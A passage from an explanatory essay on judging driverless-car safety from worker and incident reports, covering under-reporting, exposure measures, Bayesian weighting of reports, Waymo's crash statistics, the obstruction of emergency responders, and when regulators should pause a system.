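| Assumption | Officers face the car and use standard signals |
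| Limit | Streets with working lights and no smoke |

Three hundred clean trials make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, because a car that failed once in every 100 encounters would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But even at a rate below 1%, a fleet that met officers 1,000 times a week could still fail several times a week.

Workers can improve the safety case before anyone deploys the system. An officer could point out that the assumption is wrong because she often turns her back on one lane to wave another through. A nurse who knows that the fluid protocol is dangerous for dialysis patients can get the hospital to limit its use. Workers also find hazards that nobody listed. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that accident investigators often have to reconstruct events from incomplete facts, whereas incidents are frequent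 and the people involved usually survive to describe them. After deployment, workers' reports can show that the case needs to be reopened.

Without such challenges, a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

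### What one report can prove

After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes the body-camera video. If a company claimed its cars never need a human to move them out of a responder's way, this one event would refute it. Adam Hart's dialysis patient is likewise a counterexample to the claim that a fluid protocol is safe for everyone the software flags.

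The video doesn't show how often cars block emergency responses. It would look the same whether they blocked one in ten or one in ten thousand. The FAA likewise advises against using voluntary reports from pilots and controllers to measure trends.

A large number of reports can still set a minimum for how often a problem occurred. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes NASA's example of 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994. If the reports are accurate and no event was counted twice, there were at least that many overshoots.

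A single report can be a good reason to look for more. A pilot told NASA that his aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence after new wingtips were fitted. The FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and analysed the risk (NASA, 2021).

### Example 1: fewer reports, more events

Reports of a problem can fall while the problem grows. Suppose a city's firefighters file 50 reports of driverless cars obstructing them in the first year and 25 in the second. If crews reported half of all obstructions in the first year but only a fifth in the second, because nobody had replied to their reports, then obstructions rose from 100 to 125.

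true events = reports ÷ share of events reported

If crews reported 50% of events in the first year and 20% in the second, their 50 and 25 reports correspond to 100 events (50 ÷ 0.5) and 125 events (25 ÷ 0.2). Events would then have risen by a quarter while reports fell by half. The fall in reports would mean fewer events only if crews had reported more than 25% of them in the second year.

An assessor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a rise in reports as a decline in safety. If the city introduces a better form and starts answering people, reports may double with no change on the streets. Counting that increase against the city would penalize it for improving how it handles reports.

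### Example 2: a bigger fleet

Suppose the fleet in the same invented city grows from 300 vehicles to 900 over those two years. Events per vehicle fall from 0.33 (100 ÷ 300) to 0.14 (125 ÷ 900). The company can truthfully tell the city council that each car now obstructs firefighters less than half as often.

The firefighters can also truthfully say that things have got worse. If the city has 50 fire crews, the average crew went from 2 obstructions a year to 2.5. The figure per vehicle measures whether the cars have improved, but the burden on responders depends on the figure per crew. To keep that burden from growing, the company would have had to cut obstructions per vehicle to 0.11.

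Miles driven are usually a better measure of exposure than the number of vehicles, because some cars drive much more than others, but the miles have to cover the same driving as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that recorded incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose very slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was distinguishable from chance. The rate is at best a rough guide, because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California.

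### Example 3: three reports or one story

In a hypothetical warehouse, a safety assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot can restart by itself after a picker clears a jam. She judges that a worker is four times as likely to report such a restart if the hazard is real as if it isn't. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies those odds by four.

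| Evidence | Odds that the hazard is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One story that three people repeat | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Repetition adds nothing because the second and third pickers would have told the story whether or not it was true. The result also depends on the assessor's judgement that the factor is four. With a factor of two, three independent reports raise the probability only to 47%, and with a factor of eight they raise it to 98%. She can improve her guess at the factor by checking how often similar reports turned out to be right.

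An assessor should also be careful about treating silence as evidence of safety, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence where few people report. Suppose the chance of a report in any month is 20% if the hazard is real and 5% if it isn't. A report is then four times as likely if the hazard is real, but a month without one lowers the probability of the hazard only from 10% to 8.6%.

Firefighters in Portland, Oregon, want the city council to address their concerns before Waymo starts operating there, according to Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026). If those concerns come from news about Austin, they are not new evidence about what the cars do. But Portland's firefighters are still the best people to ask which of their streets a stalled car would block completely.

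Several people may also witness the same event. NASA encourages everyone involved in an aviation incident to send a separate report because the reports together give "a richer, fuller picture" (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*). Two separate accounts are stronger evidence than one that the event happened, but an assessor should still count it as one event.

### Waymo's crash record

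By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
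| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common. The company counts every crash its car was physically involved in, whoever was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car.

Waymo bases its human crash rates on police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

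Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries comes from only about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Chance can noticeably affect such a small count, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

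The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging how Waymo affects safety on today's roads, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober professional driver.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human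 drivers.

The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, and Waymo's weighting raises the human benchmark if its cars drive mostly in dangerous districts.

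Insurance claims offer another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Because police records and insurance claims have different weaknesses, their agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile.

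Other companies are harder to judge because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but that method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### Why fewer injuries and blocked fire engines can both be true

Waymo's comparison covers collisions. It includes crashes in which another driver runs into a stalled Waymo car, but not delays to an ambulance stuck behind one. To match police records, the company also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, which would exclude a fire engine that swerved round a stalled taxi and hit a parked van.

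Some of the caution built into automated cars may lead to both fewer serious crashes and new trouble for emergency crews. A car that stops when its software can't interpret a situation is unlikely to injure anyone at speed, but it may block the road. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which reports on a CNN investigation, describes both outcomes.

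The benefits and burdens also fall on different people. An assessment should therefore list each group separately, with exposure that suits the harm:

| Group | What to count | Measure of exposure | Latest published result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | Crashes with any injury | Miles | 82% fewer than human drivers |
| Pedestrians | Crashes that injure them | Miles | 93% fewer |
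| Officers and road crews on foot | Injuries, near misses, ignored signals | Hours spent directing traffic | No regular figures |
| Fire and ambulance crews | Obstructions and minutes lost | Emergency journeys | No regular figures |
| People waiting for help | Harm from delays | Emergency calls | No regular figures |

The total still matters. Officers and firefighters also benefit from fewer crashes, since they attend fewer wrecks and fewer drunk drivers pass them at the roadside. But suppose a city's injuries fall from 100 a year to 40, while injuries to officers on foot rise from 2 to 4. A report giving only the total would show a 60% improvement and omit the doubling of injuries to officers. If a software update could remove that danger, the lower total would not justify leaving it in place.

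California has started to collect some of the missing figures. Its motor vehicle department used to learn about stalled cars from news reports and social media. Under the April 2026 regulations, companies must report how long an immobilised car stood in a traffic lane and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. But a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. A car that holds up an ambulance for two minutes and then drives off by itself apparently doesn't count, and neither does one that creeps towards an officer. The department should require companies to report any delay to a responder, however the car eventually moves.

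### From a firefighter's account to an answer

Suppose a firefighter reports that a driverless taxi rolled towards her crew at a fire one night after she signalled it to stop. An interviewer should take her account the same day, by phone if she has no time for a form, and begin by asking what happened. The interviewer should separate what she saw (the car rolled forward) from what she inferred (the cameras had missed her), and should speak to her colleagues before they discuss the incident with each other. People often misjudge distance. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence can differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

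The assessor should next check the firefighter's account against the car's logs. The city should immediately ask the company to keep the video and sensor data as well, because a log entry reading "stopped for pedestrian" might be accurate but leave out the metre the car rolled before stopping. If the company won't produce the data, the assessor should provisionally accept the firefighter's account.

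To test for independence, the assessor groups the reports by event and asks each person what they saw for themselves. She should also count the people reporting. NASA once surveyed pilots about safety events and asked how many hours and flights they had flown, so that it could calculate rates. But even with good exposure figures, a rate is unreliable if the count of events is unreliable. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that, for one kind of event, 11 pilots accounted for 338 of the 350 events reported. The reviewers concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009).

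The assessor can estimate under-reporting by comparing workers' reports with the company's log, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose firefighters reported 40 obstructions, the company logged 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The firefighters reported 20 of the company's 60, or one in three. If they reported the same share of all obstructions, there were about 120 (40 × 60 ÷ 20). The two lists together contain 80 different events, so about 40 are missing from both. This assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Dramatic events are probably more likely to be on both, in which case the true total is higher than 120.

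Engineers should then try to reproduce the failure on a closed street at night, adding smoke, hoses and flashing lights one at a time. A few runs without a failure would not rule out a fault. If the car fails once in 100 runs on average, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 runs in a row without failing. So the engineers should also run the software on the sensor data recorded at the fire.

Whoever decides on the response should write down how likely the hazard is, whom it threatens and why that response is enough. The firefighter should get a reply within, say, 30 days, explaining what the investigation found and what will change. She should be able to correct mistakes in the reply, and other crews should get a version without her name.

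### Who decides, and whom to believe

The deployer should be able to restrict a system immediately, since it can act fastest. But it shouldn't make the final decision on whether its own safety case still holds. For driverless cars, that decision belongs with a regulator that publishes its reasons. In a hospital, it could belong to a committee that includes nurses and a patients' representative, with a chair from outside the department that bought the software. Workers and the company should be able to see and respond to each other's evidence.

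Almost everyone with useful evidence has an interest in the outcome. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of driverless vehicles, complains that federal crash counts don't account for miles driven or fleet size. The complaint is fair, as example 2 shows, but the obvious remedy is to make companies report their mileage, which the IIHS notes they don't have to do. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that anyone can check the published results. That is true of Waymo's collisions, but people can't check how long its cars delay ambulances.

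In 2025 NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule for less serious crashes. Companies now report them only if damage exceeds $1,000 and the driverless car either hit another vehicle or was the only vehicle involved. The AAMVA (2026), which represents state motor vehicle officials, wants regulators to collect more reports. It warns that the narrower rule can hide patterns of minor failures that are early signs of a defect. The carmakers' alliance objects that reports are a growing burden, and that even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 when it damages sensors.

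The two sides disagree partly because they want the data for different purposes. The IIHS researchers excluded most minor crashes because including them made comparisons with human drivers harder, but an engineer looking for a new fault would want to see them. Companies could keep automatic records of minor events for regulators to search, and write full reports only about serious ones.

A firefighters' union may also exaggerate, for example to win money for training. The assessor should treat the union the same way as the company. Both should hand over the records behind their claims and say in advance what test result would change their minds.

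### When to pause a system

Developers and regulators should agree on the triggers before deployment, when nobody yet has a particular incident to defend.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| One credible report of a potentially fatal event that the safety case rules out | Stop that use within a day and keep the rest running |
| Harm to any group above the limit in the safety case | Reduce the fleet, area or hours |
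| The same failure after a supposed fix | Suspend the function until an outside test |
| Missing or withheld logs | Assume the report is true until the logs arrive |
| A major update or a new city | Repeat the relevant tests before release |

How far the company should restrict the cars depends on the probability that the hazard is real, the harm it would cause and the harm the restriction would cause. Suppose a real fault would do 10 units of harm a month. After one report, the probability of a fault is 31%, so the expected harm is 3.1 units. If keeping the cars away from emergency scenes would do 1 unit of harm, the company should do it at once. If withdrawing the whole fleet would do 20 units of harm, because people would go back to more dangerous drivers, the company should not withdraw it even after three independent reports, when the expected harm from the fault is 8.8 units.

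Regulators need powers short of a ban, like those California adopted in April 2026. Without such powers, state officials had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023. A company under restrictions can now ask the state to lift them by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. NHTSA has also begun attaching conditions to some exemptions from vehicle standards, which let it change what the exempt vehicles may do as the technology develops or safety problems appear. When a restriction concerns hand signals or emergency scenes, police officers and firefighters should take part in the test before a regulator lifts it.

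### Whether anecdotes will block systems that save lives

The worry is reasonable, because a pause can hurt people too. Waymo's figures imply that there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by average human drivers instead of its cars, and about one more serious-injury crash for every five million. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took the bus. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument against demanding perfection before deployment, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place.

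A case from medicine shows both the value of reports and the danger of overreacting to them. In July 1999 American health officials suspended a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. Further studies confirmed the link, at roughly one or two extra cases per 10,000 babies, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The withdrawal was defensible in the United States, where few children died of rotavirus, but in poorer countries the disease was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006. Showing harms and benefits separately for each population would have made the case for keeping the vaccine in those countries much clearer.

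In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among nearly seven million doses. They searched for more cases, and ten days later allowed vaccination to resume with a warning. Polls showed that trust in the vaccine had fallen, so even this short pause did some harm. A pause for driverless cars can often be much narrower. Keeping them away from active fires for ten days while engineers test a firefighter's account would leave almost all their journeys unaffected.
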